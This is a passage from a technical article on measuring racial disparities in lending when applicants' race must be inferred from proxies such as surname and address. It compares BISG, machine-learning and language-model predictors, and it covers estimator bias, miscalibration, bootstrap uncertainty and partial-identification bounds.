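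Surname and address seldom meet this condition for a real lending model, which uses facts such as income, debts and credit history. Even among people with the same surname in the same neighbourhood, these facts can vary with race. The auditor could add them to Z, but would then need the racial make-up of people with each combination of surname, address, income and credit history, which census tables do not supply. Fisher and colleagues call independence given the proxies "an unsound assumption in most fair lending contexts" because race is related to approval through economic differences that surname and address only partly capture.

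The car insurance quotes in the North Carolina audit come closer to meeting the condition because they depended only on ZIP code, age and gender. A weighted estimate could then be biased only if age or gender differed by race among people with the same name and address.

### Two assumptions that rule each other out

The thresholded estimator is easy to correct under non-differential error, and the weighted estimator needs no correction under independence given the proxies. These two assumptions cannot both hold when there is a true gap and some proxy value occurs in both groups.

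For a probability, non-differential error means that within each true group the decision is unrelated to the proxies. Suppose that this and independence given the proxies both hold, and take a proxy value z that some members of a and some members of b share. By independence given the proxies,

P(Y = 1 | A = a, Z = z) = P(Y = 1 | A = b, Z = z).

Under non-differential error, the approval rate within a group does not depend on the proxies, so the left side equals μ(a), the approval rate for all of a, and the right side equals μ(b). Therefore μ(a) = μ(b), and the true gap is zero.

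One shared value is enough for the proof, and with surnames and addresses nearly every value is shared. (The proof does not carry over to non-differential error in labels alone. That is a weaker condition, because it allows approval rates to vary among people with the same label, and in contrived cases it can hold together with independence given the proxies.)

The lender who looks only at income satisfies independence given the proxies but not non-differential error, since members of b do better in the richer neighbourhood, whereas the lender who looks only at group satisfies only non-differential error. The two lenders who favour one group among neighbours satisfy neither assumption, and most real lenders probably don't either. Fisher and colleagues assume that the decision is unrelated to the proxies within each race, and try to make this more plausible by predicting race from surname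 alone.

Under that assumption, the weighted estimator always understates a gap. The difference d(Z) equals δ everywhere, and substituting this into the formula gives

weighted gap = δ × Var(p(Z)) / (P(A = a) × P(A = b)).

The fraction is the variance of the predicted probabilities divided by the variance they would have if the prediction were perfect. In the two neighbourhoods, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, with a variance of 0.04, so the fraction is 0.04/0.25 = 0.16. Weighting therefore keeps only 16% of the gap, whereas labelling keeps 40%.

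### Evidence from mortgages and small-business loans

In Chen and colleagues' mortgage data, the weighted estimator understated the gaps between white applicants and both Black and Hispanic applicants. The formula predicts this, because most people lived in tracts where white applicants had higher approval rates than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. The estimator understated the gap for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants very slightly, and far fewer people lived in tracts where white applicants did better and these applicants did worse.

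Thresholding overstated the gaps for Black and Hispanic applicants, so in this case the true gaps lay between the two estimates. The true gap can also lie outside them. Both estimates are too high for the lender who favours b among neighbours and too low for the lender who looks only at group.

Chen and colleagues' simulations isolate the effect of income differences between neighbours. The weighted estimator overstated the gap when group a had lower incomes than group b within each neighbourhood, and understated it when group a had higher incomes. When the two groups had the same incomes within each neighbourhood, the estimator stayed accurate no matter how strongly approval depended on income.

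Adding surnames does not remove the problem. Fisher and colleagues tested weighting by standard BISG probabilities on Los Angeles mortgages with randomly drawn surnames. They found a root-mean-square error of 10.6 percentage points in the ratio of Black to white approval rates, almost as large as the true ratio's 13.1-point shortfall from parity.

*Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* provides evidence from the real surnames of about 12,000 small-business owners who applied for loans through Lendio, an online marketplace, between 2017 and 2019. The researchers assigned each owner a race at random according to the BISG probabilities, so an owner with a 20% probability of being Black had a 20% chance of being labeled Black. On average, this gives the same approval rates as weighting. For the benchmark, software classified each owner's apparent race from photographs, mostly from LinkedIn,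 and people then checked the results.

With image-based race, lenders approved 6.2% of applications from Black owners and 8.5% of those from other owners, a gap of 2.3 points. With BISG, the rates were 7.0% and 8.3%, a gap of 1.3 points. The gap between Black and white owners only was 2.5 points with image-based race and 1.4 points with BISG.

The approval rates of owners whom BISG misclassified show why the gap shrank. Lenders approved 8.7% of applications from non-Black owners whom BISG labelled Black, about the same as the 8.5% for other non-Black owners. Black owners whom BISG labelled non-Black had a rate of 6.7%, closer to the 5.6% for correctly labelled Black owners than to either non-Black rate. These errors were nearly non-differential, unlike those in most of the mortgage studies.

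The benchmark is owners' perceived race, not the race they would report. In a separate set of government-backed pandemic loans, whose borrowers had reported their race, the image-based and self-reported indicators of being Black had a correlation of 0.87. The researchers argue that perceived race may be more relevant to discrimination. But if some image-based labels are simply wrong, and the errors are unrelated to approval, even 2.3 points is too low. The sample is also selective, because the researchers could match photographs to only about 8% of the firms for which BISG gave a prediction.

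Judging lenders by a weighted gap may also change how they lend. The same paper models a lender required to keep that gap below a limit. Approving a non-Black applicant with a 0.6 probability of being Black changes the weighted gap by as much as approving a Black applicant with the same probability, so the lender has no incentive to narrow the difference in approval rates between two such groups. In a version of the model fitted to the Lendio data, a rule that brought the weighted gap to zero still left true approval rates of 8.24% for non-Black applicants and 7.15% for Black applicants. This 1.09-point gap is about a quarter of the one the model predicts without regulation.

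### Better predictions, worse gaps

Predicting race more accurately can make the estimate worse, although a perfect proxy model would give the true gap. Suppose a lender approves 70% of a and 90% of b in the high-income neighbourhood, and 20% of a and 40% of b in the low-income one. Both groups have an overall approval rate of 55%, so the true gap is zero. An auditor who knows nothing about the applicants and gives everyone a probability of 0.5 gets a weighted gap of zero, which is correct. An auditor who uses their addresses predicts race more accurately but gets a gap of 16.8 points.

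Members of group a mostly live where approval rates are high, but members of group b are approved more often than their neighbours, which exactly offsets a's advantage. An auditor can learn the first fact from the addresses, but not the second. An auditor without the addresses knows neither fact and correctly finds no gap only by luck.

In *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information*, Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues (2021) found a similar disconnect in real data. They measured the gap between men and women in how often a model correctly identified people with high incomes. Unlike demographic parity, this measure compares people with the same actual outcome. The true gap was 11.5 points. They then predicted gender with seven classifiers and used the predicted labels to estimate the gap.

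The least accurate classifier used only marital status, occupation and family relationship, and was right for 82.7% of people. Its estimate of 12.0 points was the closest of the seven to the true gap. A classifier with an accuracy of 83.8% gave 20.5 points, and the most accurate one, at 84.5%, gave 12.4. All seven had similar accuracy, so the test provides little evidence about large improvements, but it shows that choosing a classifier that is a point or two more accurate doesn't guarantee a better estimate. Awasthi and colleagues also prove that, for this measure, the most accurate classifier possible can produce an estimated gap of 100 points when the true gap is zero.

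Even if errors are non-differential, the measured gap depends on which group they fall on. Awasthi and colleagues show that the best classifier for measuring a gap is sometimes the one that distributes its errors most unequally. The earlier example of 1,000 applicants, 100 of them from group b, shows how this can happen for demographic parity. The proxy model made 65 errors, 45 of them on members of a, and the measured gap was about 38% too small. If all 65 errors had fallen on members of b, accuracy would still have been 93.5%. The model would have found only 35 of the 100 members of b, but everyone it labelled b would have belonged to b. The 965 people labelled a would have included 65 members of b, or 6.7%, so the measured gap would have been only 6.7% too small.

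*Imputing Race* (Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez, 2026) is the most extensive recent comparison. It uses 267,212 pandemic loans to small businesses whose owners had reported their race, and measures racial gaps in how often the loan came from a financial technology firm instead of a conventional lender. It assigns each owner the most probable label under each of six prediction methods, and also tests a seventh method that estimates gaps without assigning labels.

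BIFSG classified individuals best overall and came closest to the true Asian–white gap. But it ranked last of the seven methods on two of the six gaps, overstating the Hispanic–white gap by more than 40% and reversing the direction of the Black–Hispanic gap. NamePrism, a classifier designed to predict nationality from names, did worst overall at classifying individuals and labelled only 3% of owners as Black, when the true share was 24%. Yet it gave the most accurate estimates of the Black–Hispanic and Black–Asian gaps. Its errors probably happened to offset each other for those pairs, so its accuracy there doesn't justify using it elsewhere.

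### Adding the decision to the prediction

More information helps if it captures what the ordinary proxies miss. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues, 2024) adds contextual variables to the prediction, most importantly the decision itself. If a lender refuses Black applicants more often than their white neighbours, a refusal is evidence about an applicant's race. A proxy model that omits the decision will, on average, underestimate the probability that refused applicants are Black and overestimate it for approved applicants.

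The lender who favours b among neighbours approves 100 of the 200 applicants, and 55 of those 100 belong to a. The auditor, using only addresses, expects 0.7 × 73 + 0.3 × 27 = 59.2 of them to belong to a. The probabilities are calibrated for all applicants together but not for approved applicants. In the high-income neighbourhood, 49 of the 73 approved applicants belong to a, so the probability for them should be 0.67, not 0.70. In the low-income neighbourhood, 6 of the 27 do, so it should be 0.22, not 0.30. With these probabilities, and similar ones for refused applicants, the auditor correctly finds 55 approvals for a, 45 for b and a gap of 10 points.

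Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues prove that this works in general. By Bayes' rule,

μ(u) = P(A = u | Y = 1) × P(Y = 1) / P(A = u).

The auditor already knows the overall approval rate, so calculating the gap requires only the group's share among approved applicants and its share among refused ones. If the average predicted probability matches the true share in both cases, a condition called mean consistency, the estimate has no statistical bias, even if individual predictions are inaccurate.

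Two versions were tested. One extends BISG by replacing the racial make-up of each neighbourhood with the racial make-up of its residents who received a particular outcome. To estimate this, it starts from census counts, gives them less weight if necessary, and adds counts from a dataset that records both race and outcome. The other version feeds the BISG probabilities, the decision and further variables into a standard machine learning method.

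For the machine learning version, they used 1,459,501 mortgage records from five eastern US states. The basic model predicted race from census tract alone, and they added the loan decision, the reason for any refusal, income and loan amount. They trained the model on 70% of the records and tested it on the rest. Its estimated approval rates were closer to the true rates for all four racial groups than the weighted estimator's, which were especially inaccurate for Black and Hispanic applicants. They tested the extended BISG on about 200,000 North Carolina voters, using party membership in place of a loan decision. Its estimates of party shares within each racial group were close to the true shares, whereas those from BISG and BIFSG were consistently too high or too low.

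Conditions in both tests strongly favoured the method. The mortgage model was trained on about a million records that contained both race and the lender's decision. An auditor with that many records from the same population could compute the gap directly from them. The results confirm that including the decision can remove the bias, but they don't show how few labelled records would be enough.

The labelled records also have to come from a setting where race and the decision are related in the same way as in the setting being audited. Suppose an auditor learns the probabilities from the lender who favours a among neighbours, whose true gap is 36 points, and applies them to the lender who favours b, whose true gap is 10. In the high-income neighbourhood, the auditor would give approved applicants a probability of 56/74, or 0.76, of belonging to a, when the correct figure is 0.67. The estimated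 gap would be 35.4 points, almost the same as the first lender's. The ordinary weighted estimate of 18.4 is much closer to the true gap.

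## Errors in the predictor itself

The formulas for the weighted estimator assume calibrated probabilities, but real proxy models are only approximately calibrated. When the probabilities are wrong, the weighted gap can be wrong too, even if the decision is independent of the protected attribute given the proxies.

### How miscalibration moves the gap

In the two-neighbourhood example, the lender who looks only at income has a true gap of 40 points. The weighted estimator recovers this gap if the auditor uses the correct probabilities of belonging to a, which are 0.7 in the high-income neighbourhood and 0.3 in the low-income one. If the proxy model overstates segregation and gives 0.8 and 0.2, the measured approval rates become 80% for a and 20% for b, a gap of 60 points. If it understates segregation and gives 0.6 and 0.4, the measured gap is 20 points.

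Checking the total number of applicants from a would not reveal either error, because all three pairs of probabilities give the correct total of 100. A model can also get the total badly wrong and the gap nearly right. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, each 0.1 too high, give a total of 120, but the approval rates are 67% and 25%, a gap of about 42 points. The error in the gap depends mostly on whether the model's errors differ between approved and refused applicants.

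### Why BISG's probabilities go wrong

BISG assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live. Greengard and Gelman (2023), in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*, isolated the effect of this assumption. They computed every input to BISG from Florida's 2020 voter file, which records the self-reported race of about 12 million voters, and then predicted the race of those same voters. Because the inputs were exact, all the error came from the assumption.

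BISG's statewide totals were close, 2.1% too low for Black voters and 1.9% too high for Hispanic voters, but its county totals were much worse. It undercounted Hispanic voters in 88% of counties, and in nearly half of all counties it missed at least a quarter of them. It undercounted Asian and Pacific Islander voters in 90% of counties. Overcounts in a few counties must have offset the Hispanic undercounts in the statewide total, but they wouldn't correct the estimates for a lender that operates only in undercounted counties. For a statewide lender, the estimated Hispanic approval rate would give too little weight to the undercounted counties, which would shift the measured gap if approval rates there were unusual.

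Greengard and Gelman correct the predictions by raking, which rescales them until they match the known number of voters with each surname in each county and the known number of voters of each race in the state. In a test with ordinary census inputs, adjusted to represent voters, raking reduced the mean absolute error in Florida from 10% to 4%. An auditor would need equivalent totals for a lender's applicants, but usually lacks the number of applicants of each race.

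The independence assumption is especially hard to defend for Asian Americans, because the census puts people of Chinese, Indian, Filipino, Vietnamese, Korean and Japanese descent in one category. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) gives the example of the surname Gupta. Asian people with that name are more likely than other Asian people to live in the eastern United States and to have a higher income. Among Asian people, the surname is therefore related to where they live and probably to loan decisions.

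The Census Bureau's surname table omits surnames with fewer than 100 bearers, which about 10% of the population have. For these people, BISG usually relies on the racial make-up of the neighbourhood. In *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) checked two million voters in Florida and North Carolina against the latest table, released in April 2026. Hispanic voters were 31% of those with unlisted surnames and 10% of the rest. The April release also includes the Bureau's first table of first names by race, so BIFSG no longer has to take one from mortgage applications.

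Census tables also describe residents rather than a firm's customers. In the earlier example of combining surname and address, the odds that the applicant belonged to b were 8:3, a probability of 0.73. Suppose members of b apply to this lender half as often as members of a with the same surname and address. Among applicants, the odds are then 4:3, and the correct probability is 0.57. An auditor who knew that members of b applied half as often everywhere could correct every probability the same way, but the relative application rate may well vary with place and income.

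In *STRATA*, Chalavadi, Leitch and Pastor (2025) built a commercial race predictor using data from two populations with very different racial compositions. The registered voters from Florida, Georgia and North Carolina were 65% white and 17% Black. The small-business owners with pandemic loans were 38% white and 49% Black, though only about a quarter of all borrowers had disclosed their race. Badrinarayanan and colleagues list adapting BISG to LinkedIn's membership as future work.

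The tables also go out of date. People are born, die and move, and immigration, intermarriage and naming fashions change how names relate to race. In a small area, the census data may show no members of a group, and BISG then gives anyone who has since moved there a zero probability of belonging to that group, whatever their surname.

### Errors that follow income

*Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records* (Argyle and Barber, 2024) applied BISG to the 2018 voter files of Florida and North Carolina, predicting race from surname, census tract and party and giving each voter the most probable label. Among Black voters, the share with a wrong label rose steeply with the tract's median income. It was about half where that income was $50,000 to $60,000 and nearly 100% in the richest tracts. White voters showed a weaker pattern in the opposite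 direction, with most errors in the poorest tracts.

Black and white Americans share many surnames, such as Brown and Johnson. For people with these names, the prediction depends mainly on the census tract, so a Black resident of a mostly white tract gets the label "white". Hispanic and Asian surnames are more distinctive, so the address matters less. Argyle and Barber found that women are harder to classify, probably because many take a husband's surname.

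As in Baines and Courchane's mortgage data, the people labelled Black were therefore poorer than Black people in general. In North Carolina, their median tract income was $41,193, compared with $48,435 for voters who reported being Black.

In Argyle and Barber's study, using BISG labels increased the gap between white and Black turnout in North Carolina in the 2016 election from 4 points to 30. However, they divided the predicted number of voters of each race by census counts of eligible citizens. A Black voter mislabelled as white was therefore missing from the numerator of Black turnout but still counted in the denominator. In a lending audit, a mislabelled applicant drops out of both, so the distortion should be much smaller.

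These label errors would occur even if the probabilities were perfectly calibrated. For example, if 5% of the Johnsons in an affluent tract are Black, the most probable label is wrong for every Black Johnson there. The weighted estimator has a calibration problem only if the probabilities are wrong on average in such tracts. Dasanaike and Imai report that they are, because BISG overestimates the white share of wealthy tracts.

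Dasanaike and Imai attribute much of the income pattern to unlisted surnames, because the pattern weakened when they replaced BISG's fallback with predictions based on the name. But they showed this weakening among voters with unlisted surnames, who were only 12% of their sample. The surnames Brown and Johnson are listed, so unlisted surnames cannot explain why BISG mislabels affluent Black voters with those names.

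### Comparing predictors

Newer proxy models use more of the name. STRATA is a neural network that processes first, middle and last names letter by letter, along with the neighbourhood's racial make-up and income. Dasanaike and Imai use a text-embedding model to convert names into numerical vectors, so that similar names get similar predictions. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) prompted general-purpose language models to classify people from their names and counties. Argyle and Barber fed BISG's probabilities, along with personal and neighbourhood data, into a random forest, a standard machine learning method.

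The table gives the percentage of each group's voters who got a wrong label.

| Test | Predictor | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argyle and Barber, Florida | BISG with tract and party | 6.7 | 33.5 | 15.1 | 47.5 |
| Argyle and Barber, North Carolina | BISG with tract and party | 6.9 | 34.1 | 23.7 | 34.0 |
| Argyle and Barber, North Carolina | BISG plus random forest | 8.3 | 27.1 | 22.6 | 34.8 |
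| Chalavadi and colleagues, three states | STRATA | 4.8 | 20.3 | 11.6 | 29.4 |
| Dasanaike, North Carolina | BISG with county | 15.0 | 46.9 | 23.0 | 39.5 |
| Dasanaike, North Carolina | Gemini 3 Flash | 15.6 | 20.0 | 15.1 | 15.5 |

Overall accuracy can hide a predictor's higher error rate for voters who aren't white. BISG was wrong for only about 15% of all voters in Argyle and Barber's test, because most voters were white and it rarely mislabelled white voters.

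Only rows from the same study and state are comparable. Dasanaike's version of BISG used the voter's county instead of their tract, which discards much of the information that separates Black from white voters. The language model's advantage would probably have been smaller against tract-level BISG. North Carolina's voter file is also public, so the model may have seen it in training. Florida's file is harder to obtain, and there Gemini mislabelled 18.3% of Black voters, compared with 51.2% for county-level BISG.

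The language model's errors were also less closely related to income. In North Carolina, BISG's error rate for Black voters rose from about 40% in the poorest areas to over 65% in the richest, whereas Gemini's showed no statistically significant trend (p = 0.06), though a weaker trend may exist. For Hispanic voters, both methods made more errors in richer areas. Rewording the prompt changed accuracy by up to 5.6 percentage points in a small test.

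A predictor that doesn't use photographs can be more accurate than one that does. On a set of local elected officials, Gemini classified 90.4% correctly from name and city, compared with 88.8% for an earlier method that combined names with photographs and 84.5% for BISG.

Chalavadi and colleagues tested several predictors on the same 981,288 voters. STRATA labelled 17.8% of non-white voters as white, compared with 28.0% for BISG and 31.2% for BIFSG. The BISG and BIFSG software returned no prediction for 10% and 22% of the voters, so their error rates cover only the remaining voters. The test voters came from the three states that supplied most of STRATA's training data, and the researchers' company sells STRATA. The first version of the paper gave a figure of 41.8% for BISG, which the researchers withdrew because it came from a different experiment.

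*How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* (2022) already reported that machine learning classifies individuals better than BISG for every group in every state the paper covered. But the weighted estimator needs probabilities, and Dasanaike's method returns only labels, so an auditor cannot use it for weighting without further work.

The gains appear smaller for the predicted probabilities. Dasanaike and Imai found that BISG, BIFSG and their own models were all reasonably well calibrated, and that their full-name model was the best. They also compared each tract's average predicted probability with its true racial make-up. In North Carolina, BISG's estimate of the Black share was off by 7.9 points in the average tract, and the full-name model's by 7.5. For the Hispanic share, the errors were 4.5 and 4.0 points. The gains were much larger among voters with unlisted surnames, for whom the error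 in the Hispanic share fell from 12.2 points to 3.0. For countries without a table of surnames by race, *ℓBISG* (2026) derives calibrated probabilities from lists of names.

Adding up STRATA's probabilities gave each group's share of the test voters to within half a percentage point, whereas counting its labels made the white share 3 points too large. As the two-neighbourhood example shows, correct totals don't guarantee a correct gap. Checking the shares at each level of neighbourhood income is more useful, since approval often depends on income. The typical error in that check was 0.25 points with probabilities and 1.81 with labels.

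Chalavadi and colleagues also measured an actual gap in how often borrowers had their pandemic loans forgiven. By reported race, the rate for Black borrowers was 0.14 percentage points higher than for white borrowers. The estimated gap was 0.15 points when weighted by STRATA's probabilities, 0.19 using STRATA's labels, and 0.08 using BISG labels. Over 99% of the loans were forgiven, so the differences are tiny and the confidence intervals overlap. The test also didn't include weighting by BISG's probabilities, so it can't show whether STRATA's probabilities measure gaps better than BISG's.

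### What the predicted category means

A proxy model predicts race as recorded in its training data. Voter files and mortgage applications mostly contain self-reported race, while criminal justice records often contain what an official wrote down. *Race and Ethnicity (Mis)measurement in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* (Finlay, Luh and Mueller-Smith, 2024) documents how operational concerns limit later corrections. A model trained on such records would partly predict how officials perceive people's race.

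A person's recorded race or ethnicity can differ between sources even when none of the records are predicted. Ennis, Porter and colleagues (2015), in *When Race and Hispanic Origin Reporting are Discrepant Across Administrative Records*, looked for ways to assign one race to Americans whose records conflict. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2021) linked administrative records in England to the 2011 census. Ethnicity matched for 90.7% of hospital records and 93.3% of records from psychological therapy services. A predictor that always gave the census answer would therefore appear wrong about 9% of the time when checked against the hospital records.

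Self-reported and perceived race define different groups, so the true gap can depend on which one is used. Perceived race may be better for studying how loan officers behave, but an auditor needs self-reported race to learn how people who identify as Black fare. An auditor who doesn't check which of the two a proxy model predicts may answer the wrong question.

BISG's categories are mutually exclusive, so probabilities of 0.5 for Black and 0.5 for white mean that a person is equally likely to belong to either group, not that the person belongs to both. Multiracial people have their own category, which names and addresses predict very poorly. In Argyle and Barber's test, BISG missed over 99% of the voters in the residual category "other".

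STRATA does little better. It correctly identified only 5.6% of "other" voters and 3.4% of American Indian and Alaska Native voters. It labelled half of the "other" voters white, even though the test had already excluded those recorded as multiracial. Weighting by probability improves the total but still overestimates it, giving 30,666 "other" voters when there were 26,130. This overstates the group's share of all voters by less than half a percentage point, but makes the group 17% too large.

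Broad categories can hide a gap completely. Suppose a lender approves 70% of white applicants, 80% of applicants from one Asian group and 40% of those from another. If the first Asian group is three times as large as the second, the combined Asian approval rate is also 70%, and the measured gap is zero. Badrinarayanan and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that BISG's set of categories is too narrow to show such differences. No correction for prediction error would reveal this gap, because the combined rate is correct.

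### Sampling error in the proxy model

More data would not remove the errors described so far. A proxy model also has sampling error, because a different training sample would have produced different probabilities. The usual confidence interval leaves out this error and accounts only for random variation in which decisions the auditor observes.

In *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates*, Lu, Wan and colleagues (2024) use a method called the dual-bootstrap to account for uncertainty from both the audited records and the proxy model's training data. An ordinary bootstrap repeatedly resamples the audited records with replacement and recalculates the gap to see how much it varies. The dual-bootstrap also resamples the training data and refits the proxy model each time, then uses that model to predict group membership for the resampled audit records and calculate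 the weighted gap. The middle 95% of the resulting gaps form the confidence interval.

The ordinary bootstrap and the dual-bootstrap can give very different intervals when the training sample is small. In a simulation with 100 training records and 5,000 audited ones, the ordinary bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true gap only 54% of the time. The dual-bootstrap's intervals contained it 94% of the time but were ten times as wide. Auditing more records without adding training data made the ordinary intervals less reliable, because they narrowed while the proxy model's error stayed the same.

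For BISG, Lu and colleagues can't resample the individual survey responses behind the Census Bureau's neighbourhood estimates, because the Bureau doesn't release them. They instead draw each neighbourhood's racial make-up from a normal distribution centred on the published estimate, with a spread based on the Bureau's figures for sampling error. They resample the surname table directly, although this step is optional because the table comes from a full census.

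In simulations of BISG with 1,000 people drawn from across the United States, the extra step in the bootstrap left the standard errors of the estimated averages for Black, white, Hispanic and Asian people unchanged to two decimal places. For American Indians and Alaska Natives, the standard error fell from 0.18 to 0.11. The survey found none of them in most neighbourhoods, and allowing for error in those zeros meant that more people counted towards the group's average. The simulated outcome was unrelated to race, so the added people were as informative as anyone else. In real data they might be less informative, and the standard error could rise.

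Lu and colleagues conclude that bias, not variance, is probably the main source of error in BISG. Their simulations support only the part about variance, because they assumed correct probabilities and an outcome unrelated to race, which ruled out bias. The evidence for bias comes from studies that compare predictions with known race. An auditor with a large dataset can therefore report a very narrow interval around the wrong gap, and the dual-bootstrap would barely widen it.

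More flexible models have more sampling error. Lu and colleagues trained a random forest on 80,000 patients and used it to estimate rates of asthma, obesity and diabetes by race among 20,000 others. The dual-bootstrap hardly changed the intervals for the four largest groups, but it doubled the width of some intervals for American Indian, multiracial and "other" patients. The difference almost disappeared when every group was equally represented in the training data.

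### Sensitivity analysis

If the size of the bias is unknown, an auditor can at least calculate how the gap would change under different assumptions about it. Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, developed such an analysis for clinical algorithms, with a case study of one that informs osteoporosis treatment. It also works for approval rates. Let r stand for the overall approval rate and w(u) for the weighted rate of group u. Let ε stand for the average error in the probability of belonging to u, predicted minus true, among approved applicants, and ε′ for the average error among refused applicants. In a large sample,

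w(u) − μ(u) = [(1 − w(u)) × r × ε − w(u) × (1 − r) × ε′] / P(A = u).

Too much weight on approved applicants raises the measured rate, and too much weight on refused applicants lowers it.

For the lender who favours b among neighbours, the auditor expects 59.2 of the 100 approved applicants to belong to a, but only 55 do, so ε is 0.042. The auditor expects 40.8 of the 100 refused applicants to belong to a, but 45 do, so ε′ is −0.042. The formula gives a rate for a that is 4.2 points too high and a rate for b that is 4.2 points too low, so the gap is 8.4 points too large, as before. The probabilities in this example are calibrated for all applicants together, so the formula covers failures of independence given the proxies as well as miscalibration.

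The auditor doesn't know ε or ε′, so they try a range of values. The weighted gap for this lender is 18.4 points. If each error could be up to 0.05 in either direction, and each group is known to make up half of applicants, the true gap could be anywhere from 8.4 to 28.4 points. The extremes occur when the errors among approved and refused applicants have opposite signs. Wastvedt and colleagues repeat the calculation on bootstrap samples to add sampling error to the range.

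In the clinical setting, one measure of interest is the false negative rate, the share of patients with a condition whom the algorithm misses. For this measure, ε is the average error among patients the algorithm misses, and ε′ is the average error among those it correctly identifies. The denominator becomes the group's share of patients with the condition, which may be available from earlier medical studies.

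The data put only loose limits on the errors. The true share of group a among approved applicants must lie between 0 and 1, so with an average predicted probability of 0.592, ε must lie between −0.408 and 0.592. Narrowing this range requires outside evidence. Published error rates by race are a poor source because they seldom show whether the predictor errs differently for approved and refused applicants.

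## What the data can and cannot determine

A sensitivity analysis requires the auditor to guess how large the errors might be. Kallus and colleagues instead asked which gaps remain possible if the auditor makes no guesses but has unlimited data linking proxy variables to decisions and, separately, to group membership. They proved that there is almost always a range of possible gaps and derived its exact endpoints.

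### Identification

Statisticians call a quantity identified if its value is determined by the distribution of the observed data, which is everything an auditor could learn from an unlimited sample. If two values of the gap are consistent with the same distribution, the gap is unidentified, and collecting more data of the same kind will never show which value is right. The identification set contains every value of the gap that is consistent with the distribution.

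If two populations look the same in both datasets but have different true gaps, any formula that uses only those datasets must be wrong for at least one of them. Kallus and colleagues therefore call any single estimate "in some sense spurious" when the gap is unidentified. An estimate can still be right, but only if the auditor has added a correct assumption.

### One free cell

In the high-income neighbourhood of the two-neighbourhood example, the lender's file shows 73 approvals and 27 refusals, and the census shows 70 members of group a and 30 of group b. The number of approvals that went to group a, x, is unknown.

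| | Group a | Group b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | x | 73 − x | 73 |
| Refused | 70 − x | x − 43 | 27 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The totals impose only three independent constraints on four unknown cells, so one cell is free to vary. No cell can be negative, so x must lie between 43 and 70. The true value is 49, but every number in that range fits the two datasets equally well. In the low-income neighbourhood, which has 27 approvals and 30 members of a, the number of approvals that went to a can be anything from 0 to 27, and the true number is 6.

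Across all neighbourhoods, group a received between 43 and 97 of the 100 approvals. If a received X approvals, b received the other 100 − X. Each group has 100 members, so the gap is 2X − 100 percentage points. The true gap could therefore be anywhere from −14 to +94 points.

A lender at the lower end of the range approves every member of b in the high-income neighbourhood and no member of a in the low-income one. A lender at the upper end does the same with a and b swapped. Both would produce the same file as the actual lender, whose gap is 10 points. The addresses do narrow the range, since an auditor without them would know only that half of the applicants belong to a and half got loans, which allows any gap from −100 to +100.

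### When the data fix the gap

The free cell is fixed when one of the totals is zero. If everyone in a neighbourhood belongs to group a, all of its approvals went to group a. If the lender approves everyone in a neighbourhood, each group's approvals equal its number of applicants. The two datasets therefore determine the gap if either the group or the decision is certain at every proxy value, even if which one is certain varies between values.

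Kallus and colleagues prove that the data cannot determine the gap if proxy values leave both the group and the decision uncertain for some share of applicants, however small. At least two different gaps then fit the data. Surnames and addresses leave both the group and the decision uncertain for many people.

The lender that looks only at income meets the condition because it approves everyone in one neighbourhood and nobody in the other. The auditor can see this in the lender's file without assuming anything. Assuming independence given the proxies would also reduce the identification set to a single value for any lender, but the auditor could not check that assumption with these two datasets.

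### The sharp bounds

The limits on x are a case of the Fréchet-Hoeffding inequalities, which say how much two events can overlap when only their separate probabilities are known. Let p(z) be the probability that someone with proxy variables z belongs to a, and m(z) the approval rate among people with those proxies. Then

max{0, p(z) + m(z) − 1} ≤ P(A = a, Y = 1 | Z = z) ≤ min{p(z), m(z)}.

The upper limit holds because applicants who are both in a and approved cannot outnumber either the members of a or the approved applicants. For the lower limit, 70% of applicants in the high-income neighbourhood belong to a and 73% were approved. These shares add up to 143%, so at least 43% of applicants there must be in both groups.

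To get the approval rate for a, average the joint share over all proxy values and divide by P(A = a). The same inequalities hold for b with 1 − p(z) in place of p(z). Subtracting b's highest possible rate from a's lowest gives

lowest gap = E[max{0, p(Z) + m(Z) − 1}] / P(A = a) − E[min{1 − p(Z), m(Z)}] / P(A = b),

and subtracting b's lowest possible rate from a's highest gives

highest gap = E[min{p(Z), m(Z)}] / P(A = a) − E[max{0, m(Z) − p(Z)}] / P(A = b).

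These bounds are sharp, meaning the data are consistent with every gap between them and with none outside them. The lowest approval rate for group a and the highest for group b can occur together because, at each proxy value, any approval that doesn't go to a goes to b. Every gap in between is also possible because x can take any value between its limits.

Subtracting the lowest gap from the highest shows what makes the set wide:

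width = E[min{p(Z), 1 − p(Z), m(Z), 1 − m(Z)}] / (P(A = a) × P(A = b)).

The width of the set depends on the smallest of four shares in each neighbourhood: group a, group b, the approved and the refused. In both neighbourhoods the smallest share is 0.27, so the width is 0.27/0.25 = 1.08, or 108 points. If 95% of each neighbourhood belonged to its majority group and the approval rates stayed at 73% and 27%, the smallest share would be 0.05 and the set would run from 36 to 56 points. An auditor could then be sure that the lender approved a more often than b. If instead the approval rates were 95% and 5% and where people live did not change, the set would be just as narrow, running from 30 to 50 points, so a proxy that predicts the decision well is as useful as one that predicts the group well.

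The bounds for the four lenders, in percentage points, are as follows.

| Lender | True gap | Weighted gap | Identification set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours b among neighbours | 10 | 18.4 | −14 to 94 |
| Looks only at income | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Favours a among neighbours | 36 | 19.2 | −12 to 92 |
| Looks only at group | 100 | 16 | −20 to 100 |

With correct probabilities, the weighted gap always lies within the set of gaps that fit the data, because the data are consistent with decisions being independent of group given the proxies. The thresholded gap can lie outside this set. For the lender who looks only at income, thresholding gives a gap of 100 points, although the only gap that fits the data is 40. For the lender who looks only at group, the true gap is at one end of the set, so an auditor can't dismiss the ends as unrealistic without assuming something about how the lender behaves.

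### Confidence intervals around the bounds

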